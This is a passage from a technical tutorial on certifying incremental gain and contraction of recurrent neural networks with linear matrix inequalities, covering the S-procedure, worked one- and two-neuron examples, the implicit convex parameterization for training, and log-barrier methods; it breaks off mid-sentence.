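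An ordinary recurrent network, $x_{t+1} = \phi(Wx_t + Uu_t + b)$, is the case $A = 0$, $B_1 = I$, $B_2 = 0$, $C_1 = W$ and $D_{12} = U$. Setting $B_1 = 0$ and $D_{21} = 0$ removes the neurons' influence and leaves a linear model. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a widely used kind of recurrent network, do not fit the form because they multiply the outputs of some neurons by those of others.

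Now subtract the equations of one run from those of another. The biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel:

$$\begin{aligned} \Delta x_{t+1} &= A\,\Delta x_t + B_2 \Delta u_t + B_1 \Delta w_t,\\ \Delta v_t &= C_1 \Delta x_t + D_{12} \Delta u_t,\\ \Delta y_t &= C_2 \Delta x_t + D_{22} \Delta u_t + D_{21} \Delta w_t. \end{aligned}$$

These equations are linear, but they do not determine $\Delta w_t$, which depends on where the two runs are and not only on how far apart they are. All the proof uses about $\Delta w_t$ is the constraint on slope-restricted activation functions. For slopes between 0 and 1 it reads

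$$\Gamma_t = 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta w_{t,i}\,(\Delta v_{t,i} - \Delta w_{t,i}) \ge 0,$$

where $i$ runs over the neurons and the multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ form the diagonal of $\Lambda$.

### The proof in five steps

1. **Choose a storage function.** Let $V_t = \Delta x_t^\top P\,\Delta x_t$ with $P \succ 0$. This number measures how much of the past disturbance is still in the state. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two states agree.

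2. **Require a balance at every step.** The change in $V$ should satisfy
$$V_{t+1} - V_t + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}|\Delta y_t|^2 - \gamma|\Delta u_t|^2 + \Gamma_t \le 0.$$
Without $\Gamma_t$, this is a rule of bookkeeping. An input difference may add up to $\gamma|\Delta u_t|^2$ to the store, and every output difference has to draw at least $|\Delta y_t|^2/\gamma$ from it.

3. **Write the balance as a matrix inequality.** After we substitute the difference equations, the left-hand side is a quadratic expression in $\Delta x_t$, $\Delta w_t$ and $\Delta u_t$. Let $G = \begin{bmatrix} A & B_1 & B_2 \end{bmatrix}$ and $H = \begin{bmatrix} C_2 & D_{21} & D_{22} \end{bmatrix}$ be the matrices that turn these three differences, stacked in this order, into $\Delta x_{t+1}$ and $\Delta y_t$. The expression is nonpositive for all values of the three exactly when
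$$\begin{bmatrix} P & -C_1^\top\Lambda & 0\\ -\Lambda C_1 & 2\Lambda & -\Lambda D_{12}\\ 0 & -D_{12}^\top\Lambda & \gamma I \end{bmatrix} - G^\top P\,G - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,H^\top H \succeq 0.$$

4. **Use the sign of the quadratic constraint.** In two real runs of the model $\Gamma_t \ge 0$, so dropping it from the balance can only lower the left-hand side. Therefore
$$V_{t+1} - V_t \le \gamma|\Delta u_t|^2 - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}|\Delta y_t|^2.$$

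5. **Sum over time.** Add these inequalities from $t = 0$ to $T$. On the left every intermediate value of $V$ cancels, which leaves
$$V_{T+1} - V_0 \le \gamma\|\Delta u\|_T^2 - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\|\Delta y\|_T^2.$$
Since $V_{T+1} \ge 0$, multiplying by $\gamma$ and rearranging gives
$$\|\Delta y\|_T^2 \le \gamma^2\|\Delta u\|_T^2 + \gamma V_0.$$

The last line is the incremental gain bound, where $d(a,b) = \gamma\,(a-b)^\top P\,(a-b)$ accounts for different initial states. The same $P$ applies at every time step, so the bound holds for runs of any length.

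The matrix inequality in step 3 treats $\Delta w_t$ as a free variable, so it must hold even for values that no neuron could produce. Without $\Gamma_t$ it would usually fail, because an arbitrarily large $\Delta w_t$ could fill the store with nothing in the balance to offset it. $\Gamma_t$ is negative for many impossible combinations, which makes the balance easier to satisfy in cases the bound does not need to cover. This technique is known in robust control as the S-procedure. Its drawback is that $\Gamma_t$ can be positive for combinations that do occur, and the balance is then stricter than the bound requires.

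With fixed weights, the unknowns are $P$, $\Lambda$ and $\gamma$. The term $1/\gamma$ is not linear, but we can multiply the inequality by $\gamma$ and treat $\gamma P$ and $\gamma\Lambda$ as the unknowns. This gives an LMI in which $\gamma$ appears only as $\gamma^2$, so minimising $\gamma^2$ is a semidefinite program. For a network with ten states, ten neurons and one input, the matrix is 21 by 21 and there are 66 unknowns: 55 in $P$, ten multipliers and $\gamma^2$. The definition of $\gamma$ varies between papers. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), which extends the argument to control loops containing a neural network and an uncertain component, $\gamma$ is the square of the gain, so the certified bound is $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

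Frank, Aspandi and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Recurrent Neural Network to Identify Ship Motion in Open Water*, use one matrix inequality to bound both the ordinary and the incremental gain of tanh networks without biases. This works because tanh satisfies the sector condition and the slope restriction with the same limits, so the algebra is the same whether the vectors are signals or differences between signals.

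The published proofs contain a few misprints, but the theorems still hold. In the paper on recurrent equilibrium networks, Revay and colleagues print $V_{t+1} - V_t < \Gamma_t \le 0$, although $\Gamma_t$ is nonnegative and the upper bound should be $-\Gamma_t$. Frank and colleagues reverse the signs of the two storage terms, so the sum as printed does not yield their conclusion. Manchester and colleagues omit the term $B_2\Delta u$ from the difference equations but include it in the inequality that follows.

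### Contraction from the strict inequality

Suppose the matrix in step 3 is positive definite and not merely semidefinite, and give both runs the same input, so that $\Delta u_t = 0$. The strict inequality leaves a margin: for some $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$V_{t+1} - V_t \le -\varepsilon|\Delta x_t|^2.$$

Let $\bar p$ and $\underline p$ be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $P$. Then $V_t \le \bar p\,|\Delta x_t|^2$, so $V$ shrinks at each step at least by the factor $1 - \varepsilon/\bar p$. Translated back into ordinary length,

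$$|\Delta x_t| \le \sqrt{\bar p/\underline p}\;\alpha^t\,|\Delta x_0|, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \varepsilon/\bar p} < 1.$$

This is the definition of contraction, with $K = \sqrt{\bar p/\underline p}$. If $P$ weights some directions much more heavily than others, $K$ is large and the two runs may move apart before they converge.

To prove contraction alone, we can drop the rows and columns for $\Delta u$ and the output term, which leaves the smaller condition

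$$\begin{bmatrix} P & -C_1^\top\Lambda\\ -\Lambda C_1 & 2\Lambda \end{bmatrix} - G_0^\top P\,G_0 \succ 0, \qquad G_0 = \begin{bmatrix} A & B_1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Revay and colleagues show that this condition implies a finite gain for any input and output weights. As $\gamma$ grows, the output term shrinks toward zero because it has a factor of $1/\gamma$, and $\gamma|\Delta u_t|^2$ eventually outweighs every product of $\Delta u_t$ with another difference. The full inequality therefore holds for some large enough $\gamma$, though the argument doesn't give a useful value for it.

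Contraction limits how long a model can remember its inputs. In *Stable Recurrent Models*, Miller and Hardt (2018) prove that if each step multiplies the distance between two states by at most $\lambda < 1$, the model behaves almost like one that sees only the last $k$ inputs. If $\lambda = 0.9$ and a single input can move the state by at most 1, then the 66 most recent inputs determine the state to within 0.01. That model cannot perform a task that depends on an input from a thousand steps earlier.

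### One neuron worked in full

Take the model

$$x_{t+1} = \tanh(0.5x_t + u_t), \qquad y_t = x_t.$$

Here $A = B_2 = 0$, $B_1 = 1$, $C_1 = 0.5$, $D_{12} = 1$, $C_2 = 1$ and $D_{21} = D_{22} = 0$. With a single state and a single neuron, $P$ and $\Lambda$ are numbers, which we call $p$ and $\lambda$. The matrix from step 3 becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} p - 1/\gamma & -0.5\lambda & 0\\ -0.5\lambda & 2\lambda - p & -\lambda\\ 0 & -\lambda & \gamma \end{bmatrix}, \quad\text{or}\quad \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 & 0\\ -0.5 & 1 & -1\\ 0 & -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix} \text{ for } p = \lambda = 1,\ \gamma = 2.$$

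The quadratic expression that belongs to the second matrix is a sum of two squares,

$$\tfrac12(\Delta x - \Delta w)^2 + \tfrac12(\Delta w - 2\Delta u)^2,$$

so it is never negative. The matrix is positive semidefinite and the incremental gain is at most 2. The non-strict inequality is as much as we can have at $\gamma = 2$, because both squares vanish when $\Delta x = \Delta w = 2\Delta u$. For every $\gamma$ above 2 the same $p$ and $\lambda$ satisfy the strict inequality.

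A different choice of $p$ and $\lambda$ cannot improve the bound. Put $\Delta x = \Delta w = 2$ and $\Delta u = 1$ into the expression for the first matrix, and both unknowns cancel:

$$4(p - 1/\gamma) - 4\lambda + 4(2\lambda - p) - 4\lambda + \gamma = \gamma - 4/\gamma.$$

This is negative for every $\gamma$ below 2, and no bound below 2 holds for the model itself. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero, so for small signals the model is almost $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$, in which a constant input of size $\epsilon$ eventually gives an output of $2\epsilon$. For two runs that start from the state zero, one with zero input and one with a constant input of 0.01, the ratio of the output difference to the input difference is about 1.997 after a thousand steps. The ratio approaches 2 for smaller inputs and longer runs. A constant input of 1 gives an output of only 0.895, because tanh flattens out.

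Next let the inputs differ by 1 at the first step only, with one of the two runs staying at zero. The bookkeeping of step 2 then looks like this:

| Step | $\Delta u$ | $\Delta x$ | Stored, $V$ | Added, at most $2(\Delta u)^2$ | Drawn, at least $\tfrac12(\Delta x)^2$ | Limit on next $V$ | Actual next $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.580 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.762 | 0.580 | 0 | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.132 |
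| 2 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.132 | 0 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

The output difference over the whole run has norm 0.87, well below the allowed limit of 2. A single pulse affects this model only mildly, and the worst case is a small, steady disturbance.

The gain inequality shows that, once the inputs agree, the stored amount $V$ falls to half or less at each step. The smaller condition for contraction gives a better rate. With $p = \lambda = 1$, it shows that $V$ falls to a quarter or less at each step, so the distance between the runs falls to half or less. The factor of 0.5 for the distance cannot be reduced, because the slope of the map at zero is exactly 0.5.

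The LMI is unnecessary for one neuron, because the step-by-step bound $M/(1-L)$, with $L = 0.5$ and $M = 1$, also gives 2. It becomes worthwhile when there are several states.

### The older test on the recurrent weights

For the ordinary network $x_{t+1} = \phi(Wx_t + Uu_t + b)$ there is a simpler test, which Miller and Hardt take over from earlier work. The norm $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If the slopes of $\phi$ lie between 0 and 1, then for two runs with the same input

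$$|\phi(Wx + Uu + b) - \phi(W\tilde x + Uu + b)| \le |W(x - \tilde x)| \le \|W\|\,|x - \tilde x|,$$

so the model contracts whenever $\|W\| < 1$. During training, Miller and Hardt enforce this by computing the singular values of $W$ (its stretching factors along perpendicular directions) after each update and reducing any that are too large.

Now let the recurrent weights be

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2\\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

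Its norm is 2, so the test fails. Yet the initial state has no effect after two steps. The second neuron receives nothing from the state, so its output is the same in both runs after one step. The first neuron depends on the state only through the second, so its output is the same after two. In the weighted norm $\sqrt{\Delta_1^2 + 16\Delta_2^2}$, the difference at least halves at every step. For example, a difference of $(0,1)$ has weighted length 4, and at most 2 after one step.

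For this network, the full matrix inequality holds with $U = I$, $y = x$, $V$ proportional to $\Delta_1^2 + 5.83\,\Delta_2^2$, and a gain bound of $\gamma = 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$. This bound equals the exact gain for tanh or ReLU. The step-by-step bound does not exist here, since $L = 2$.

Revay and Manchester (2019), in *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*, give an example in which the difference does not simply die out after two steps. Their network has ReLU activations and the recurrent weights

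$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.8 & 1\\ 0 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix},$$

with norm 1.44. It contracts with $P$ diagonal and entries 1 and 10.

The norm test is a special case of the matrix inequality. For an ordinary network the contraction condition is

$$\begin{bmatrix} P & -W^\top\Lambda\\ -\Lambda W & 2\Lambda - P \end{bmatrix} \succ 0.$$

If $P$ is diagonal and we choose $\Lambda = P$, the Schur complement reduces the matrix inequality to $P - W^\top P W \succ 0$. *A networked small-gain theorem based on discrete-time diagonal stability* (2024) notes that, for any positive definite $P$, this means $P^{1/2}WP^{-1/2}$ has norm below 1, where $P^{1/2}$ is the positive definite matrix whose square is $P$. So $W$ shrinks every nonzero vector when we measure length with $P$. Setting $P = I$ gives the old test, $\|W\| < 1$.

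Letting $P$ have off-diagonal entries admits still more networks. Consider

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0.7 & 0.7\\ -0.7 & -0.7 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Its norm is 1.4, and no diagonal weighting brings it below that. But both neurons depend on the state only through the sum $x_1 + x_2$, and an increase in the sum pushes one neuron up and the other down. Since neither activation function decreases, the two effects partly cancel, and each step multiplies a difference in the sum by a number between −0.7 and 0.7. The matrix inequality captures this with

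$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 1.1 & 1\\ 1 & 1.1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = 1.1\,I.$$

| Choice of $P$ and $\Lambda$ | Condition on $W$ | Rows (0, 2), (0, 0) | Rows (0.7, 0.7), (−0.7, −0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P = \Lambda = I$ | $\lVert W\rVert < 1$ | fails | fails |
| $P = \Lambda$, diagonal | $P - W^\top P W \succ 0$ | holds | fails |
| any $P \succ 0$, diagonal $\Lambda$ | the full contraction inequality | holds | holds |

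The restrictions matter even without activation functions. A linear model is stable exactly when some $P$, possibly with off-diagonal entries, satisfies $P - A^\top P A \succ 0$. The matrix inequality in the feedback form therefore covers every stable linear model, as Revay and colleagues prove. The norm test and the diagonal version exclude some stable linear models.

Requiring a network to pass the norm test hurts performance less than these examples suggest, at least on some tasks. Miller and Hardt retrained ordinary recurrent networks under the constraint $\|W\| < 1$ on four language and music benchmarks. The constrained networks matched the unconstrained ones on two benchmarks, did slightly better on word prediction and did slightly worse on character prediction. They explain this by saying that either these tasks don't need long memory or the unconstrained networks don't have it. The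 results are little evidence about simulating a physical system with slowly decaying vibrations, where the model needs long memory.

### Why the eigenvalues of the weights are not enough

A linear model is stable when its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$, is below 1. This criterion is simpler to check than searching for $P$, but applying it to $W$ does not ensure that a recurrent network forgets its initial state. Builders of echo state networks relied on it for years. These networks need to forget their initial state because their recurrent weights are random and fixed, and only their output weights are trained on data. *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property* (Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel, 2012) gave analytical examples in which the criterion holds but the network does not forget.

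A small network shows what goes wrong. Let $x_{t+1} = \tanh(Wx_t + u_t)$ with

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5\\ 1.5 & -1.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are zero, so without the activation functions any difference between two runs would vanish in two steps. But if the input is held at $(-1.5, -20)$, the second neuron stays almost exactly at −1 regardless of the state. The first then follows $x_{t+1} = \tanh(1.5x_t)$, which has stable rest states near 0.86 and −0.86. Runs that start from $(0.1, -1)$ and $(-0.1, -1)$ settle at different ones, so the difference between them never vanishes. The eigenvalues are zero only because the two neurons cancel each other, and this input stops the cancellation by saturating the second neuron.

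*Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) therefore treats the spectral radius of the linearised model as a local test, valid for small deviations, and uses the norm test and a weighted matrix inequality for global claims. A test based on diagonally weighted norms would be unsound if it accepted values even slightly above 1. *State-space systems as dynamic generative models* (2024) gives two-by-two matrices for which forgetting fails although the smallest diagonally weighted norm is arbitrarily close to 1, including one for which it is about 1.02.

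### Sufficient, but not necessary

For linear models, the matrix inequality gives the exact gain. The blocks for $\Delta w$ disappear, leaving the classical bounded real lemma, in which the inequality is both necessary and sufficient. With neurons in the loop, the inequality is only sufficient. Finding $P$ and $\Lambda$ proves the bound, but the model may still satisfy the bound for a given $\gamma$ even if the solver shows that none exist.

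The failure can be complete. In the model

$$x_{t+1} = \tanh(2x_t + u_t) - \tanh(2x_t + u_t)$$

the state is zero after one step whatever happens, so the model contracts and its gain is zero. As with the memoryless network $y = \phi(u) - \phi(u)$, however, the quadratic constraint does not capture that the two neurons cancel. It allows a difference to double at every step, so the inequality certifies no finite $\gamma$ at all.

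If a test fails, it is therefore worth trying a less conservative one. For recurrent networks in general, *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022) derives a sufficient condition that is less conservative than the published conditions it is compared with and becomes an LMI for some architectures. In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the shape of ReLU and relate its inputs and outputs over several time steps. They prove that relating them over more steps never makes the best bound worse. Their bounds are on the ordinary gain, not the incremental gain.

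## How can the weights and the proof be searched for together?

A semidefinite program can search for the storage matrix and the multipliers when the weights are fixed, but during training the weights are also unknown. Miller and Hardt avoid a joint search by using the test $\|W\| < 1$, which fixes the proof in advance. Revay and colleagues instead rewrite the model in new unknowns, so that a single linear matrix inequality constrains the weights, the storage matrix and the multipliers together.

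### Where convexity fails

From here on, $X$ denotes the storage matrix, because Revay and colleagues use $P$ for something else. The fixed-weight inequality contains the terms $A^\top X A$ and $\Lambda C_1$, which are linear in the unknowns $X$ and $\Lambda$ when $A$ and $C_1$ are known. If $A$ and $C_1$ must be found too, these terms become products of unknowns, and the average of two solutions may not be a solution.

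Manchester and colleagues show this with two stable linear models:

$$A_a = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_b = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 2 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac12(A_a + A_b) = \begin{bmatrix} 0.25 & 1\\ 1 & 0.25 \end{bmatrix}.$$

$A_a$ and $A_b$ each have a spectral radius of 0.5, but their average has a spectral radius of 1.25, so it is unstable and no storage matrix can certify its stability.

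The product $\Lambda C_1$ makes the joint search nonconvex even when every model involved is contracting. For the single neuron $x_{t+1} = \tanh(cx_t + u_t)$ with storage weight $p$ and multiplier $\lambda$, the contraction condition is $p(2\lambda - p) > \lambda^2c^2$. It holds for $c = 0.9$, $p = \lambda = 1$, and also for $c = 0$, $p = 1$, $\lambda = 100$. It fails at their average, $c = 0.45$, $p = 1$, $\lambda = 50.5$, where the left side is 100 and the right side is about 516. The averaged neuron still contracts, but the averaged $p$ and $\lambda$ do not prove it.

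### The implicit form

Revay and colleagues multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix $E$ and the equation for the neurons' inputs by $\Lambda$:

$$\begin{aligned} E x_{t+1} &= F x_t + \tilde B_1 w_t + \tilde B_2 u_t + \tilde b_x,\\ \Lambda v_t &= \tilde C_1 x_t + \tilde D_{12} u_t + \tilde b_v. \end{aligned}$$

The output equation and $w_t = \phi(v_t)$ stay as they were. The search runs over $E$, $F$, $\Lambda$ and the matrices with tildes. Once it is over, division gives back the ordinary weights:

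$$A = E^{-1}F, \quad B_1 = E^{-1}\tilde B_1, \quad B_2 = E^{-1}\tilde B_2, \quad C_1 = \Lambda^{-1}\tilde C_1, \quad D_{12} = \Lambda^{-1}\tilde D_{12},$$

and likewise the biases. The product $\Lambda C_1$ is now the single unknown $\tilde C_1$, so it no longer causes any difficulty.

The storage matrix takes one more step. Let

$$X = E^\top P^{-1} E$$

with a new unknown $P \succ 0$. Then $A^\top X A = F^\top P^{-1} F$, and since this term enters the inequality with a minus sign, the Schur complement can turn it into linear entries of a larger matrix. But $X$ also enters on its own with a plus sign, and there $E^\top P^{-1}E$ is on the wrong side. With plain numbers, $e^2/p \ge 1$ holds for $(e,p) = (1,1)$ and for $(3,9)$, but at the midpoint $(2,5)$ the ratio is only 0.8.

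The remedy is a lower bound that is linear in both unknowns:

$$E^\top P^{-1}E \succeq E + E^\top - P.$$

To prove it, expand a square:

$$(E-P)^\top P^{-1}(E-P) = E^\top P^{-1}E - E - E^\top + P.$$

The left-hand side is positive semidefinite because $P^{-1}$ is. It is zero exactly when $E = P$, and the bound is then an equality. The bound comes from *Convex Parameterizations and Fidelity Bounds for Nonlinear Identification and Reduced-Order Modelling* (Tobenkin, Manchester and Megretski, 2017), which states it for vectors and applies it to a wider class of models.

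### The two constraints

Replacing $X$ by $E + E^\top - P$ gives the constraint for a finite gain, here for slopes between 0 and 1:

$$\begin{bmatrix} E + E^\top - P & -\tilde C_1^\top & F^\top\\ -\tilde C_1 & 2\Lambda & \tilde B_1^\top\\ F & \tilde B_1 & P \end{bmatrix} \succ 0.$$

For a prescribed gain $\gamma$ the matrix gets a row and column for the input and another for the output:

$$\begin{bmatrix} E + E^\top - P & -\tilde C_1^\top & 0 & F^\top & C_2^\top\\ -\tilde C_1 & 2\Lambda & -\tilde D_{12} & \tilde B_1^\top & D_{21}^\top\\ 0 & -\tilde D_{12}^\top & \gamma I & \tilde B_2^\top & D_{22}^\top\\ F & \tilde B_1 & \tilde B_2 & P & 0\\ C_2 & D_{21} & D_{22} & 0 & \gamma I \end{bmatrix} \succ 0.$$

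Every entry of the matrix is linear in the unknowns, including $\gamma$, which one can fix beforehand or include in the search. Revay and colleagues print an equivalent version that swaps the transposes on the two blocks for $\tilde D_{12}$. For ten states, ten neurons, one input and one output, the matrix is 32 by 32.

This condition proves the gain bound. Taking Schur complements gives the fixed-weight inequality with $E + E^\top - P$ in place of $X$. Since $X$ is at least as large, the fixed-weight inequality also holds, and summing over time with $V_t = \Delta x_t^\top E^\top P^{-1}E\,\Delta x_t$ gives the bound as before.

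The constraint also guarantees that the division at the end is possible. Its first diagonal block forces $E + E^\top \succ P \succ 0$, so $z^\top(E + E^\top)z > 0$ for every nonzero $z$. If $Ez$ were zero for some nonzero $z$, this quantity would be zero too, so $E$ must be invertible. $\Lambda$ is invertible because its diagonal entries must be positive.

Suppose a search over models with one state and one neuron ends at $E = 2$, $P = 1$, $F = 0.6$, $\tilde B_1 = 0.8$, $\tilde C_1 = 1$ and $\Lambda = 2$, with $\tilde B_2 = 0$ and $\tilde D_{12} = 2$. The finite-gain matrix is

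$$\begin{bmatrix} 3 & -1 & 0.6\\ -1 & 4 & 0.8\\ 0.6 & 0.8 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

which is positive definite. Dividing by $E$ and $\Lambda$ gives $A = 0.3$, $B_1 = 0.4$, $C_1 = 0.5$ and $D_{12} = 1$. Without biases, the model is

$$x_{t+1} = 0.3x_t + 0.4\,\phi(0.5x_t + u_t).$$

Each step multiplies the difference between two runs under the same input by a factor between 0.3 and 0.5, so the model contracts. The model's storage weight is $E^2/P = 4$, but the constraint uses the smaller value $2E - P = 3$ in its place.

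The same change of variables works for other requirements. Revay and colleagues use it to impose general incremental integral quadratic constraints, including passivity, on recurrent equilibrium networks. They also prescribe how fast runs with the same input must converge, by replacing $P$ in the first diagonal block with $P/\alpha$ for a fixed $\alpha < 1$. They call $\alpha$ the contraction rate, but $\alpha$ is the factor by which the storage function shrinks at each step. The distance between two runs shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt\alpha$ per step, up to a constant.

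### No model is lost

A lower bound in place of the true storage matrix looks like a new source of conservatism. It does exclude some values of the unknowns. It excludes no model, however. Take any weights for which the fixed-weight inequality holds strictly with some $X$ and $\Lambda$, and set

$$E = P = X, \quad F = XA, \quad \tilde B_1 = XB_1, \quad \tilde B_2 = XB_2, \quad \tilde C_1 = \Lambda C_1, \quad \tilde D_{12} = \Lambda D_{12}.$$

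Now $E + E^\top - P = X$, and the new constraint is the same as the fixed-weight inequality. In the one-neuron example, setting $E = P = 4$, $F = 1.2$ and $\tilde B_1 = 1.6$ gives the same model, and the constraint then uses the full storage weight of 4.

The set of stable matrices, of course, remains as non-convex as it was. What has changed is the meaning of a midpoint. For $A_a$ and $A_b$ we can use the storage matrices with diagonals $(1, 6)$ and $(6, 1)$. Averaging $E$ and $F$ gives

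$$E = \begin{bmatrix} 3.5 & 0\\ 0 & 3.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad F = \begin{bmatrix} 0.25 & 1\\ 1 & 0.25 \end{bmatrix},$$

so $A = E^{-1}F$ is the earlier average divided by 3.5, with spectral radius 0.36. The path between the two models bends around the unstable ones.

Any remaining conservatism therefore comes from the quadratic storage function and the multipliers that describe the activation functions, both of which the fixed-weight proof already used. No choice of $E$ makes the proof work for the earlier network $\tanh(2x_t + u_t) - \tanh(2x_t + u_t)$. The search can still find a model with the same behaviour by setting $B_1 = 0$, but it will never return the original weights.

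Tobenkin and colleagues allow a nonlinear function $e(x)$ in place of $Ex$, which makes the storage function non-quadratic. They prove that their set of models contains every model, within the chosen families of functions, that a quadratic storage function can show to be stable. It may also contain others. However, computing each new state requires solving $e(x_{t+1}) = z$ numerically, whereas a linear $E$ needs to be inverted only once.

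### Is $E$ needed at all?

Setting $E = P$ loses nothing, so one could impose it from the start, as Frank and colleagues do when training networks to predict a ship's motion. They define $\tilde A = XA$, $\tilde B = XB$ and $\tilde C = \Lambda C$, where $X$ is the storage matrix, and obtain a linear matrix inequality in $\gamma^2$. It differs from the constraint above, with $E = P$, only by an overall factor of $\gamma$. For a given gain, both versions admit the same models, apart from biases.

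The two versions differ in the number of unknowns. The network with ten states and ten neurons has 341 weights. Frank and colleagues' version adds 65 unknowns for the storage matrix and the multipliers. Revay and colleagues' version adds 165, because it also includes the 100 entries of $E$. The extra freedom gives the optimiser many descriptions of the same model to move through, but there is little experimental evidence on whether this helps. Revay and Manchester found that an implicit network trained much more easily than an explicit one in a simulated example, but they also drew the two networks' initial weights from different distributions, with three times the variance for the explicit network.

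In their tutorial, Manchester and colleagues explain $E$ in a second way. They treat the next difference $\Delta x_{t+1}$ as a free variable and add to the balance a multiple of the model equation, which is zero in every real run. Multiplying $\Delta x_{t+1} - A\Delta x_t - B_1\Delta w_t$ by an unknown matrix $E$ produces the products $EA$ and $EB_1$, and replacing these with new variables $F$ and $\tilde B_1$ gives the implicit form. In this derivation $P$ is the storage matrix, and there is no need to complete a square. The resulting inequality looks slightly different but admits the same models, since setting $E = P$ again turns it into the fixed-weight inequality.

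### What the set contains

The model set contains every stable linear model. If $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ is stable, some $X \succ 0$ satisfies $X - A^\top X A \succ 0$. Setting $E = P = X$, $F = XA$, $\tilde B_1 = 0$ and $\tilde C_1 = 0$, with any positive $\Lambda$, splits the finite-gain constraint into $X - A^\top XA \succ 0$ and $2\Lambda \succ 0$, which both hold. The bounded real lemma extends the argument to a prescribed $\gamma$, so in that case the set contains every stable linear model with a gain below $\gamma$.

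**The contracting implicit networks of Revay and Manchester.** With one layer, these have the form $Ex_{t+1} = \phi(Kx_t + \tilde Bu_t + b)$ and satisfy

$$\begin{bmatrix} E + E^\top - P & K^\top\\ K & P \end{bmatrix} \succ 0, \qquad P \text{ diagonal}.$$

We can keep $E$ and $P$, and set $F = 0$, $\tilde B_1 = I$, $\Lambda = P^{-1}$ and $\tilde C_1 = P^{-1}K$. The multiplier matrix $\Lambda$ has to be diagonal, and it is because $P$ is diagonal. Taking Schur complements reduces the finite-gain constraint to $E + E^\top - P - K^\top P^{-1}K \succ 0$, and the condition above reduces to the same inequality.

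Setting $E$ and $P$ to the identity in the last condition reduces it to $I - K^\top K \succ 0$, that is, $\|K\| < 1$, which defines the stable networks of Miller and Hardt.

The new set of networks is strictly larger than both earlier sets, since it includes the network with recurrent weights $(0.7, 0.7)$ and $(-0.7, -0.7)$, which no diagonal weighting can certify.

Revay and colleagues claim that their model set includes all previously published sets of stable recurrent networks, which is slightly too broad. Revay and Manchester allow activation functions with slopes between −1 and 1 and several layers per time step, but the containment proof covers only one layer and activation functions that never decrease. Miller and Hardt also gave stability conditions for LSTMs, which do not have the form that Revay and colleagues use. The remark that this form can approximate any dynamical system on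 a bounded domain, given enough neurons, applies only before the constraint is imposed, because a contracting model cannot imitate a system with two stable rest states.

### Convex constraints, non-convex loss

Training usually minimises the simulation error

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{T} |y_t - \tilde y_t|^2,$$

where $\tilde y_t$ is the recorded output and $y_t$ the output of the model when it runs on its own. The constraint set is convex, but $J$ is not, because each state depends on the one before and the weights multiply themselves over time.

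A linear model that Miller and Hardt use for a related purpose illustrates this. Let $x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t$ start from zero with a constant input of 1, and let the desired output also be 1, so that $a = 0$ is correct. The state after three steps is $1 + a + a^2$, and half its squared error is $\tfrac12(a + a^2)^2$. With $E = P = 1$, $a$ equals $F$ and the constraint is $-1 < F < 1$. The loss is 0.004 at $F = -0.9$, rises to 0.031 at $-0.5$ and falls to zero at 0. Gradient descent from $-0.9$ therefore moves away from the correct answer, towards the edge of the feasible set.

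The constraint does remove the worst behaviour of the loss. After a hundred steps of the recurrence, the derivative of the same half squared error with respect to $a$ is 4 at $a = 0.5$ and about $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ at $a = 1.1$. Miller and Hardt prove that gradient descent diverges on this problem if it starts outside the interval from −1 to 1, even with step sizes that shrink like $1/i$.

Earlier work also made the loss convex. One option is to minimise the equation error, the error of predicting a single step from recorded data, but small one-step errors may accumulate when the model runs freely. *Convex Optimization In Identification Of Stable Non-Linear State Space Models* (2010) instead minimises a convex upper bound on the simulation error. Tobenkin and colleagues build such bounds by letting the states vary freely and adding a penalty that vanishes when the states obey the model equations.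 If a model in the set generated the data, its bound is zero, so the method recovers that model exactly.

This depends on model equations that are linear in the parameters, as in polynomials with unknown coefficients. In a neural network, $\tilde C_1$ and $\Lambda$ appear inside the activation function, so even the equation error is non-convex. Revay and colleagues therefore minimize the original loss by gradient descent, with a barrier that keeps the unknowns inside the feasible set. Training may end in a poor local optimum, but the gain bound still holds because it depends only on feasibility.

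Revay and Manchester argue that convex constraints are still worth having, because projecting onto a convex set is easy and a barrier makes the problem little harder than the unconstrained one. To choose starting weights by projection, they draw a random recurrent matrix $A$, which may well be unstable, and look for a nearby contracting implicit network by minimising the sum of the squared entries of $AE - K$ over the feasible $E$, $K$ and $P$. The more obvious distance, between $A$ and $KE^{-1}$, would not be convex. The problem as printed also needs a fixed scale, because halving $E$, $K$ and $P$ together leaves the network unchanged and the constraint satisfied but cuts the objective to a quarter.

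## How does a log-barrier keep the proof valid during training?

Gradient descent does not enforce the constraint on the weights. Each step lowers the simulation error, and if a more sensitive model than the constraint allows fits the recorded data better, repeated steps lead out of the feasible set. Outside this set, the current $P$ and $\Lambda$ no longer give a valid proof for the weights. A log-barrier is a term in the loss that grows without limit as the model approaches the edge of the set from inside. The constraint must still be checked after every step, because a finite step can jump over the barrier.

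### The objective

Revay and colleagues minimise

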